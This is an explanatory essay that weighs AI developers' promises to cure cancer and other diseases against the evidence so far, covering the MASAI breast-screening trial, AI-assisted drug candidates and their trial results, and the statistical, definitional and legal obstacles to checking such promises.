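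The paper sets future generations aside, so it leaves out the consideration that changed the break-even risk most in the cancer example. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* criticises both Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei for arguing that AI development should go faster, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

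### Who may accept the risk

Comparing superintelligence to surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient can agree to an operation, and a surgeon who operated without asking would do wrong even if the odds were good. Nobody has asked the world's 8.2 billion people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence. If all five premises were true, they would show that building it quickly was a good gamble, but not that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had the authority to take that gamble for everyone else. Altman's complaint about the "terrible sales pitch" of cures in return for obedience comes close to this objection, though it applies to his own company too.

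People also have different interests in the timing. Bostrom finds that those who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than those who are young, healthy and comfortable. Developers may have their own reasons to hurry, and the risk to their own lives may not make them cautious enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. An ageing executive who hopes to live for centuries can therefore be sincere about the danger and still move too fast for everyone else.

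Supporters of speed can reply that delaying AI also imposes a choice on people who have not agreed to it, such as patients dying of cancer. The host of the Center for Humane Technology interview calls this the "invisible graveyard" argument, referring to the people who would have lived if society had moved faster.

This reply shows that no choice can have everyone's consent, so requiring consent can't mean giving each person a veto, but it doesn't show that companies should decide. Societies already make patients wait for new drugs, but they give that power to regulators who answer to elected governments and courts and do not profit from the decision. Dying patients can sometimes try unproven drugs because they bear most of the risk themselves, whereas a risk of extinction would fall on everyone, including people who never agreed to it.

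Patients disagree about whether expected cures justify building powerful AI quickly. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one-in-four chance of breast cancer. In a passage that Transformer quotes, she wrote that she "will wait a little longer for a cure" if waiting allows society to approach powerful AI more carefully. She can accept that delay for herself, but someone with six months to live may want AI developed faster.

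## What AI has delivered in medicine so far

In a large randomised trial, AI helped doctors find cancer. It has also helped companies design a few drugs that have reached the last stages of testing. Nearly all of these results come from narrow medical AI.

### Breast screening in Sweden

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, covers software that flags suspicious findings in images or during procedures. The evidence that this software helps is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials in both areas.

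MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the largest of the breast screening trials, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, software first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

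The researchers published their results in three parts. The first covered 80,033 women and mainly checked whether AI was causing radiologists to miss cancers. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Later results showed a clearer difference in detection. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 paper by an expert panel, gives the rates as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29%, and reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. This matters because many screening programmes are short of radiologists.

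Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main endpoint was therefore the number of interval cancers, cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93).

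This difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. The site ecancer nevertheless published a press text stating that AI reduces later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%, which the trial did not establish.

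Sensitivity, the share of cancers found by the end of the follow-up that screening had caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant improvement. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

These figures do not show how much the women benefited. Radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards. Some of the remaining 60 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women were treated earlier. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, but the researchers did not test whether that difference was due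 to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would require many more women and a longer follow-up.

Studies without random assignment have also found higher detection, with increases of 17% and 18% in the two the panel cites. MASAI is good evidence for using AI in medicine, but the software it tested only reads mammograms, and hospitals can use that software whether or not anyone builds a more powerful general model.

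### General models in clinics

Evidence on general-purpose models is thinner. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied about 40,000 visits to Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi that worked with OpenAI on the project. Some clinicians had an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's general models, that checked their decisions and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better.

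Doctors also use AI scribes, which write up consultations. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (August 2026) notes that scribes have made care more expensive by documenting it more thoroughly. It also says that even the most advanced models could not yet produce "miracle treatments". Reducing errors in clinics would be very valuable, especially where doctors are scarce, but it means using existing treatments better.

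### The drugs closest to approval

By mid-November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, came to the same conclusion in October.

Zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, is the closest. Plaque psoriasis is an immune disease that causes itchy, scaly patches on the skin. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, though the company's head of research is wary of calling it an AI drug. The Japanese company Takeda now owns the drug.

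Takeda (2026) reports two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. On zasocitinib, 62% of patients had an adverse event and 3% had a serious one, compared with 47% and fewer than 1% on placebo.

A later trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a rival pill that blocks the same protein. Stein Gold, who led the trial, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. The FDA is reviewing zasocitinib and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

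If the FDA approves the drug, many patients will have a considerably better pill. Nimbus's software, which is narrow AI, helped find a better molecule for a protein that biologists already knew was a good target. This is different from discovering what causes a disease nobody can treat.

### Rentosertib and the target that AI chose

Rentosertib comes closer to what the AI companies promise, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs and which no existing drug can reverse. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine found it. One AI system identified a protein, TNIK, as a likely cause of scarring, and another generated molecules to block it. The company took about 18 months to go from target to candidate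 drug. It then tested the drug in animals and in 78 healthy volunteers.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial of rentosertib in patients, a phase 2a trial with 71 people. For 12 weeks, 18 took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day and 17 took a placebo. The main endpoint was safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each rentosertib group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

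The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the placebo group (from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). An average rise is encouraging in a disease that normally gets steadily worse. But chance could explain the 119 ml difference between the groups, because a rough calculation from the intervals puts its margin of error at slightly more than 119 ml. The 60 mg result was also the best of three doses, which makes a lucky result more likely. Data on quality of life were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC, although patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing.

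Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose in a larger, phase 3 trial. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the plan is to treat about 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year and compare the drug with a placebo. The main results should arrive in October 2029.

This trial alone will take about three years, twice as long as the search for the target and the molecule. Even if AI had cut that 18-month search to nothing, patients would get the drug only 18 months sooner. Insilico says in *AI Meets IPF* that it now needs 13 months on average to choose a candidate, while the industry takes two and a half to four years. That saves time, but only in the early part of a drug's development.

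Generate Biomedicines, another company using narrow AI, has an antibody for severe asthma in phase 3. The company used AI to make the antibody bind tightly to its target and last long enough in the body for patients to need only one injection every six months. Each of the two trials should include 786 people, with results expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug-design company, has not yet tested a drug in people. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion. With two earlier rounds of $600 million and $2.1 billion, that makes $7.7 billion in less than two years. In the announcement, the company described its results as preclinical, and Hassabis said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials". His target of starting trials by the end of 2026 was already a year later than his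 original one, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026).

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs reported that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, the latest version of DeepMind's system, on a difficult test of predicting how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. Even with more accurate predictions, the company has not so far got a drug into trials on schedule. The engine counts as narrow AI because it is a specialised system. But the company said in its November statement that it also used software agents that reason about biology, so the line between narrow and general AI may become harder to draw.

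### Cancer drugs and drugs that failed

The cancer results are the most relevant to the promises of Altman and Amodei, but they are still early. IntuitionLabs lists several drugs that companies designed with AI or related computer methods. Iambic Therapeutics' drug for cancers with a protein called HER2 produced partial responses (substantial tumour shrinkage) in 28% of the patients whose tumours doctors could measure. A lymphoma drug from Schrödinger had a response rate of 22%. Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported a lasting partial response in one woman whose ovarian cancer had resisted standard chemotherapy. In a trial of Relay Therapeutics' breast cancer drug, the typical patient went 11 months before the disease got worse.

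These patients often have few options left, so the results are worth having, but they fall far short of a cure. Most patients on the Iambic and Schrödinger drugs did not respond, and a tumour that shrinks can grow back. Trials like these also cannot show whether patients live longer, which usually takes a large trial with a comparison group.

Recursion is testing a drug in people with familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition that fills the bowel with polyps and very often leads to cancer. After 13 weeks, the typical patient's polyp burden had fallen by 43%. It is still unknown whether this prevents cancer.

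Other candidates have failed, or their developers have given up on them:

| Drug and developer | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Entered trials in 2020 as the first AI-designed drug in people; the developers dropped it in 2022 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Safe in a trial with 91 adults, but missed its goals for itch and inflammation in 2023 |
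| EXS21546, Exscientia | Cancer | The developer stopped in 2023, doubting that any dose would do enough good without too much harm |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo; the developer dropped it in 2025 |
| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Leukaemia | The developer stopped in 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment |
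| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | A blood marker that should have fallen rose instead |

Exscientia and Sumitomo said they had finished the exploratory research for DSP-1181 in under 12 months, compared with about four and a half years for a typical drug. News coverage concentrated on that speed, but the drug did not work. Verge's drug raises a different problem, because the company had used AI to choose its approach to ALS. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, counts the drug among the field's high-profile setbacks.

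### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

Most drugs fail no matter who designs them, so a list of failures is not very informative without a comparison. The usual source is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), which counts how many drugs from AI-focused companies had passed each trial phase. The trade association BIO published industry-wide averages in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021).

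| Stage | AI-discovered drugs | All drugs | Cancer drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% | 52% | 49% |
| Phase 2 | About 40% | 29% | 25% |
| Phase 3 | Too few to say | 58% | 48% |
| Regulator's review | None completed | 91% | 92% |
| From phase 1 to approval | Unknown | 7.9% | 5.3% |

AI-discovered drugs do much better than average in phase 1. In phase 2 their advantage is small or absent, depending on which industry average one uses. BIO puts the industry's phase 2 success rate at 29%, while ProMarket puts it at about 40%. Jayatunga and colleagues also consider the AI drugs' phase 2 record comparable to the historical average.

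This pattern makes sense if AI is better at designing molecules than at understanding disease. Success in phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule's properties, and Jayatunga and colleagues argue that AI is good at getting these right. In phase 2, a well-made molecule will still fail if the theory about the disease is wrong. Some of the phase 1 advantage may also come from companies choosing well-studied targets, which carry less risk of unexpected side effects whether or not a company uses AI.

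The 2024 analysis covered only about two dozen drugs, and fewer still had finished phase 2. IntuitionLabs cites a newer count, presented at a large cancer conference in 2026, of 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials with some help from AI. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and only eight had completed phase 2. A drug can complete a phase without succeeding in it. If four of those eight had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

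Suppose, though, that the phase 1 advantage is real and applies to cancer. If 85% of AI-discovered cancer drugs pass phase 1 and then do as well as other cancer drugs, the share that reach approval is

0.85 × 0.246 × 0.477 × 0.92 = 9.2%.

That is a large improvement on 5.3%, and would mean many more cancer drugs for the same number of trials. But more than nine in ten would still fail. To do much better, AI would have to improve the odds in phases 2 and 3, where most of the money and time go. An AI that understood disease much better than people do might manage that, which is roughly what Amodei expects of powerful AI. We can't tell from the drugs tested so far whether he is right, because they came from narrower and mostly older systems.

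### Proteins designed by a general model

Frontier AI has come closest to making a new medicine with protein designs tested in the laboratory. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job biologists usually give to specialised models. Laboratory tests found signs of binding to all five target proteins. UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) reported that about 11% of the designs bound.

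A general-purpose model's ability to do this at all is striking, and it supports the view that general AI will learn to do specialised scientific work. But specialised models still helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result is partly an achievement of narrow AI. Narrow AI had also done the same kind of work earlier. Zambaldi and colleagues (2024), in *De novo design of high-affinity protein binders with AlphaProteo*, reported that the share of DeepMind's designs that bound ranged from 9% to 88% across seven targets. The two sets of targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that protein design needs a general model.

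A protein that binds to its target is a long way from being a treatment. It has to bind tightly, without binding to similar proteins, and attach at a spot where it changes what the target does. That change has to affect the disease, which researchers test first in cells and then in animals. Meanwhile, they must check that they can manufacture the protein, that it stays in the blood long enough, and that the immune system does not attack it. Most proteins can't survive the stomach or get into cells by themselves, so patients usually need injections and the target usually has to be outside the cell. If the protein meets these requirements and looks safe in animals, the developer can ask regulators for permission to begin phase 1 trials.

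A better success rate at binding would therefore help less than it might seem. If a laboratory tests 1,000 designs and 11% bind, it has 110 proteins to choose from, and a company would normally take only one or two into trials. Raising the rate to 50% would save some laboratory work, but the chosen protein would face the same later tests.

Good results in people don't guarantee that development will continue. Absci, a company that designs antibodies with specialised AI, began testing one for inflammatory bowel disease in May 2025. Six months later, early data showed that it lasted longer in the body than older rivals, as its designers had intended. Absci decided not to pay for further development itself and looked for a partner.

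## Why promises of cures are hard to check

Even in late 2036, it may be unclear whether Amodei was right about cancer. The answer would be clear if nobody died of it, or if it killed as many people as it does now, but the most likely result is in between, with fewer people dying of some cancers for several reasons at once. People could then argue indefinitely about what he had promised and whether AI deserved the credit.

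### Choosing a definition afterwards

Amodei told investors that four diseases would be "relics of the past". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hoped that today's children would grow up to think of disease as people now think of scurvy, smallpox and bubonic plague. Those three are relics in different senses. Vaccination wiped out smallpox. Scurvy still occurs, but getting enough vitamin C prevents it. Plague still infects people every year, but antibiotics usually cure it if treatment starts early. Cancer could become a relic in the sense that plague is, even if many people still got it.

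Politicians have made softer promises. In October 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced two AI supercomputers that his department would build with the chipmaker AMD. According to Fortune, he said they could help turn "most cancers" into "manageable conditions" within five or eight years. Some cancers, such as chronic myeloid leukaemia, are already manageable. It used to kill most patients within a few years, but since 2001 a pill called imatinib has controlled it. Patients now live almost as long as other people their age, though most have to stay on treatment. Wright could count that disease as beaten, although people who expect a cure to end the need for pills would disagree.

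"Cancer" also covers many diseases, some much deadlier than others. In the United States about 95% of men with testicular cancer are alive five years after diagnosis, compared with about 13% of people with pancreatic cancer. A company that cured one rare tumour could truthfully announce that its AI had cured a cancer, and many people would think it had cured all cancers.

Amodei was more careful about cures in his essay than in his video. He suggested that new cancer cases and deaths might both fall by 95% or more, though he expected some rare types to persist. He thought Alzheimer's disease could be prevented but that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. For heart disease, he forecast only "improved treatment".

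### What makes a drug "AI-discovered"

Charlotte Deane, a professor at the University of Oxford, says in the BBC's *How AI uncovers new ways to tackle difficult diseases* that there is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug, and that people did much of the work on every example so far. IntuitionLabs notes that neither the FDA's approval records nor ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of trials, shows whether AI helped to discover a drug. Anyone counting these drugs therefore has to decide which ones qualify. Besides the count of 117 drugs presented at the 2026 cancer conference, another count from the same year gives more than 173 programmes.

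The strictest rule in common use counts a drug only if AI both identified the target and designed the molecule. The lung drug rentosertib qualifies, since *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* credits Insilico's software with both. IntuitionLabs uses a looser rule that leaves the decision to the developer, counting a drug if its developer formally attributes the choice of target or the design substantially to AI. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* finds that companies apply the label to drugs ranging from those where AI helped find a promising first molecule to those where AI drove the whole discovery process.

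Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill now under FDA review, shows how much depends on the rule. Nimbus began working on it in 2016 with Schrödinger, a chemistry software company. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes physics-based simulations that calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. The chemists first came up with 4,000 ideas for molecules, used the simulations to pick 46 to make, and found nine that met their requirements.

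Then researchers at Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells the rival pill deucravacitinib, confirmed that a different site on the protein made a better target. The Nimbus team switched to that site and screened 2.4 million compounds by computer. They developed one group of compounds partly because it resembled a structure Bristol Myers Squibb had published. They had a drug candidate within two years of the switch.

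Schrödinger calls these methods "physics-based" and never mentions AI in its account. But Graham Heap, who leads the zasocitinib programme at Takeda, described the same collaboration as "AI assisted design" in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*.

| Rule for calling a drug "AI-discovered" | Zasocitinib | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| AI did the work without human scientists | No | No |
| AI chose the target and designed the molecule | No | Yes |
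| AI designed the molecule, whoever chose the target | Only if physical simulation counts as AI | Yes |
| The developer formally credits AI with much of the target choice or design | Depends on Takeda's wording | Yes |
| AI helped with at least one step | Yes | Yes |

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027, some people will call it the first AI-discovered drug to reach patients, and others will say that chemists have designed drugs on computers for decades. Both can be right, depending on how they define "AI-discovered". A company also benefits from stressing the AI's role to investors, but it has to stress the chemists' role when it applies for an American patent, because the courts accept only humans as inventors.

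The definition of an AI drug also affects success rates. Lopes, Coletti and colleagues (2025), in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, explain that the much-cited analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues used a broad definition, which included targets, molecules and vaccines that AI had found, and old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. Under this definition, 21 out of 24 candidates had succeeded in phase 1 and four out of ten in phase 2. A stricter definition would lower the phase 2 rate from 40% to 25% if it removed two of the successes, or raise it to 50% if it removed two of the failures. Future Medicine's *Decoded Drugs* asks how many of the 67 drugs in the Boston Consulting Group's count were "truly born from AI", and says the distinction is unclear.

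### Sharing out the credit

Credit would be hard to divide even with a better definition. Zasocitinib needed Bristol Myers Squibb's biology, Schrödinger's simulations, Nimbus's chemists and Takeda's trials. Without any one of these, patients would not be about to get the pill, so each of the four companies could claim all the credit. *Computer-aided drug discovery* describes a similar mixture of contributions in a list of AI-assisted drugs now in trials. AI helped researchers choose targets or improve molecules, but the drugs also needed a great deal of ordinary chemistry, pharmacology and laboratory testing to reach the clinic.

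Checking promises of cures will get harder as AI systems do more of the research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that discoveries will come from many AI agents at several institutions, with some proposing ideas and others criticising or testing them. It proposes keeping a detailed record of each contribution, which software could use to divide the income from a discovery. Such a record would show who did what, but not whether a human scientist would have had the same idea six months later.

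That second question matters more to someone deciding whether to accept more powerful AI. A patient gains from AI only to the extent that the treatment is better, cheaper or earlier than it would otherwise have been. So the most useful measure of AI's contribution is the number of years saved or deaths avoided compared with what would have happened without it.

### What would have happened anyway

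Nobody can observe the counterfactual. The best substitute for cancer is the existing trend, and Amodei's essay gives one: death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades. If that continues for ten years, the rate in 2036 will be

0.98^10 = 0.82

times its present level, a fall of 18% with no speedup at all.

Suppose the death rate falls by 40%. An AI company might claim the whole 40%, but only 22 percentage points of it would be above the trend. Even that figure is uncertain, because the earlier trend might not have continued without AI. Deaths might have fallen by only 1% a year, as the benefits of people giving up smoking ran out, or by 3%, as newer drugs spread. AI's possible contribution would then be between 14 and 30 points.

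Some of those newer drugs were developed without frontier AI. European Medical Journal's *Review of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) Annual Meeting 2026* reports phase 3 results suggesting that the drug daraxonrasib lengthens the lives of people whose pancreatic cancer has spread. Its developer was already testing it in patients in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If pancreatic cancer kills fewer people in 2036, daraxonrasib will be part of the reason, but a graph of deaths and AI spending would show only that deaths fell as spending rose.

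A clinical trial avoids this difficulty by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo or an older treatment. Researchers can't do the same with AI as a whole, since they can't randomly assign some countries to go without it. They can sometimes test single uses of AI this way, as the Swedish mammography researchers did.

### Survival rates that rise while nobody lives longer

The most familiar cancer statistic, the five-year survival rate, is the percentage of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. It works well for comparing treatments in a randomised trial, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of progress over time. AI is likely to make it more misleading.

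Earlier diagnosis can raise a cancer's five-year survival rate without postponing any deaths, an effect statisticians call lead-time bias. Suppose a man's cancer will kill him at 70 whatever doctors do. If they diagnose it when he is 67, he lives for three more years and doesn't count as a five-year survivor. If a better scan finds it when he is 60, he lives for ten years after the diagnosis and does count, but he still dies at 70, after spending seven extra years knowing that he has cancer. If every patient were like him, the better scan would raise the five-year survival rate from 0% to 100%.

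Overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, distorts the survival rate further. Suppose 100 people have dangerous cancers and 40 of them are alive after five years, a survival rate of 40%. A new test then finds harmless tumours in another 50 people, all of whom live. The survival rate rises to 60%, or 90 of 150 patients, even though the same 60 people have died.

After doctors in South Korea began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid gland, the country's rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose to 15 times its 1993 level by 2011, but deaths from the disease hardly changed. Many of the patients had their thyroids removed and needed hormone pills for the rest of their lives.

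AI that reads scans finds more cancers and often finds them earlier, so it would raise five-year survival rates even if it saved no lives. It probably helped some women in the Swedish trial, but survival rates could not show how many. Better detection also raises the number of new cases, which would make real progress look like failure against Amodei's goal of cutting new cases by 95%.

The death rate in the whole population is a much better measure, because finding a tumour earlier does not by itself change how many people die. But the rate must be adjusted for age. The number of Americans who die of cancer each year has risen since 1991 because the population has grown and aged, while the age-adjusted rate has fallen, so a politician could truthfully cite either figure.

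### Markers that improve while patients don't

Finding out whether a drug reduces deaths takes years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an easier measurement that they hope will predict how patients fare. The best results so far for AI-assisted drugs are mostly on measurements of this kind, such as lung capacity, tumour size or number of polyps.

Surrogates sometimes fail to predict whether a drug will help patients. In 2008 the FDA gave early approval to bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because in one trial it had roughly doubled the time before the disease got worse, from about six months to eleven. Later trials found a smaller delay and no evidence that patients lived longer, and the drug had dangerous side effects, including bleeding and heart failure. The FDA withdrew that approval in 2011. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared clumps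 of protein from the brain, although two large trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed patients' decline. The drug's maker abandoned it in 2024.

A drug can change a marker without affecting the cause of the disease, or help in one way and harm in another. An AI that searches millions of molecules for the largest change in a marker may be especially likely to find drugs that improve the marker and little else. Amodei recognises this danger, writing that research on ageing may most need reliable markers that are "non-Goodhart-able". The term refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it their target.

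### Deadlines after the decision

People usually make promises to influence a decision, and that decision usually comes before anyone can check whether the promise was kept. Anthropic made its video for people who would decide within weeks whether to buy shares. "Less than a decade" runs until November 2036. By then Americans will have voted in three more presidential elections, and many of the original investors will have sold. The residents of Saline Township will have lived beside a data centre for years before they can tell whether anyone cured cancer there, and they won't be able to undo its construction.

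Long deadlines are unavoidable in medicine, so setting one doesn't show bad faith. A speaker can make the promise easier to check by adding earlier milestones, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis gave none with the promises quoted earlier.

Conditions also protect forecasts from being proved wrong. Constantin reports that in the video, Amodei followed his forecast about the four diseases by saying that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". Strictly, the condition applies only to the age of miracles. But if the diseases are still here in 2036, a defender could easily say that "we" did not do it right, perhaps because governments regulated too much or hospitals changed too slowly. Amodei did not specify what doing it right involves, so no outcome could prove him wrong.

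Some conditional promises are easy to check. With "If this drug passes phase 3, we will apply for approval within six months," anyone can see whether the drug passed. The condition in Amodei's 2024 essay, the arrival of powerful AI, is only partly checkable. His definition is fairly detailed, and includes the ability to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, but nobody is responsible for declaring that it has been met. He thought powerful AI might come as early as 2026, but if a critic measured his predictions from that year, he could reply that it had not yet arrived.

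### Who could check

Drug regulators are the strictest judges of medical claims, but they assess one product at a time. The FDA decides whether a company has shown that a drug works for a particular condition and is safe enough. It doesn't assess who deserves credit for discovering the drug or whether a whole disease will disappear. According to IntuitionLabs, the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI gives seven steps for judging whether a model's output is credible for a specific use. The guidance applies to evidence that companies give to regulators and leaves out drug discovery.

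The FDA also forbids companies from promoting an experimental drug as safe or effective before approval. Takeda therefore can't advertise zasocitinib as a proven treatment for psoriasis while the FDA is reviewing it, even after successful phase 3 trials. The rule doesn't cover Amodei, who isn't selling a drug, so he can say that cancer, heart disease and two other groups of illness will be gone within ten years.

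But he was selling shares, and American securities law is stricter about claims made to investors. A 1995 law protects companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts if they include meaningful warnings, but that protection does not cover initial public offerings. Investors in such an offering can sue over misleading statements in the offering documents and, under a separate provision, in a recorded sales video.

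Investors would still struggle to win a lawsuit over a forecast like this one. Courts tend to dismiss vague optimism as something no sensible investor would rely on. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about registration statements, the Supreme Court also held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors would have to show that the speaker did not believe the opinion, or made it misleading by leaving out facts about its basis. Amodei's "I think" presents his forecast as an opinion, so the wording matters legally as well as rhetorically.

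The time limits are an even bigger obstacle. Investors have at most three years to sue under the main rules on offerings, and five under the general rule against fraud. Those periods end in late 2029 and late 2031, at least five years before anyone can say whether the four diseases have become relics. A court can examine what Amodei knew and believed in 2026, but it can't hold him liable just because the prediction fails. These rules also protect investors, rather than patients or people who live near a data centre.

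Securities law works much better against false claims about the present than against promises about the future. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for saying they used AI in ways they did not. A drug company that falsely told investors its AI had designed a molecule could face a similar penalty.

Journals can check the evidence for a particular treatment, but they don't review speeches that promise cures. Leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial and state its main endpoint before it starts. Readers can then see whether the researchers later switched to a more flattering endpoint, but only if someone compares the published results with the original plan. When Ben Goldacre and colleagues examined 67 trials in five leading journals, they found that only nine had reported their outcomes as planned. They wrote letters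 to correct the other 58, and the journals published 23 of them. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework* notes that much of the data on how AI-discovered drugs perform comes from the companies themselves.

Forecasting sites and prediction markets are useful because somebody has to write down exactly what would count before anyone can bet. They can also produce a probability now, without waiting until 2036. But markets handle distant, unlikely events badly. Suppose a contract pays $1 if cancer deaths fall by 95% within ten years, its price is 10 cents, and the true chance is 2%. A trader who sees the mistake can buy the opposite contract for 90 cents and expect to get back 98 cents on average, a return of 9% over ten years, or about 0.9% a year. A government bond would pay more, so the wrong price could last for years unless the exchange pays interest on the money.

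Prediction markets work better for questions that will resolve soon, such as whether the FDA will approve zasocitinib by the end of March 2027. They can't show how much credit AI deserves unless the question's author has found a way to measure it.

### Testing the "less than a decade" promise

People can check a promise of a cure if it specifies a disease, a measurable outcome, a date, and how much of the result will be due to AI. Here is how four of the promises compare.

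| Promise | Disease | Measurable outcome | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, video, 2026 | Four broad groups | None; "relics of the past" | November 2036 | Not stated |
| Amodei, essay, 2024, on cancer | Cancer | 95% fewer cases and deaths | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Progress that would otherwise take 50–100 years |
| Wright, 2025 | "Most cancers" | None; "manageable conditions" | 2030–2033 | Not stated; the machines would "help" |
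| Altman, Michigan, 2026 | Cancer | None; "cured" | None | Not stated |

The video gives a date clear enough to check. It also names four diseases, but each is a large family, and "mental illness" covers everything from phobias to schizophrenia. It doesn't define the outcome or AI's contribution clearly enough to check. Amodei's essay is clearer on both, even though he presented it as a set of guesses. The video's forecast is firmer but, apart from the date, harder to check than Amodei's.

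Combining the video's deadline with the essay's number gives a claim that could fail:

> In 2036, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States will be at least 95% lower than in 2026. An independent panel, appointed in 2027 and using rules it publishes that year, will attribute at least half of the fall beyond what a steady 2% yearly decline would produce to treatments or tests that AI designed or whose targets AI chose.

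The American rate was about 142 deaths per 100,000 people in 2023, so the claim requires it to fall to about seven. If the rate keeps falling by 2% a year, a 95% fall will take about 148 years. To get there in ten, it would have to fall by an average of 26% a year. The panel would have to use judgement to decide AI's share, but its members would at least have chosen their rules before they knew the answer.

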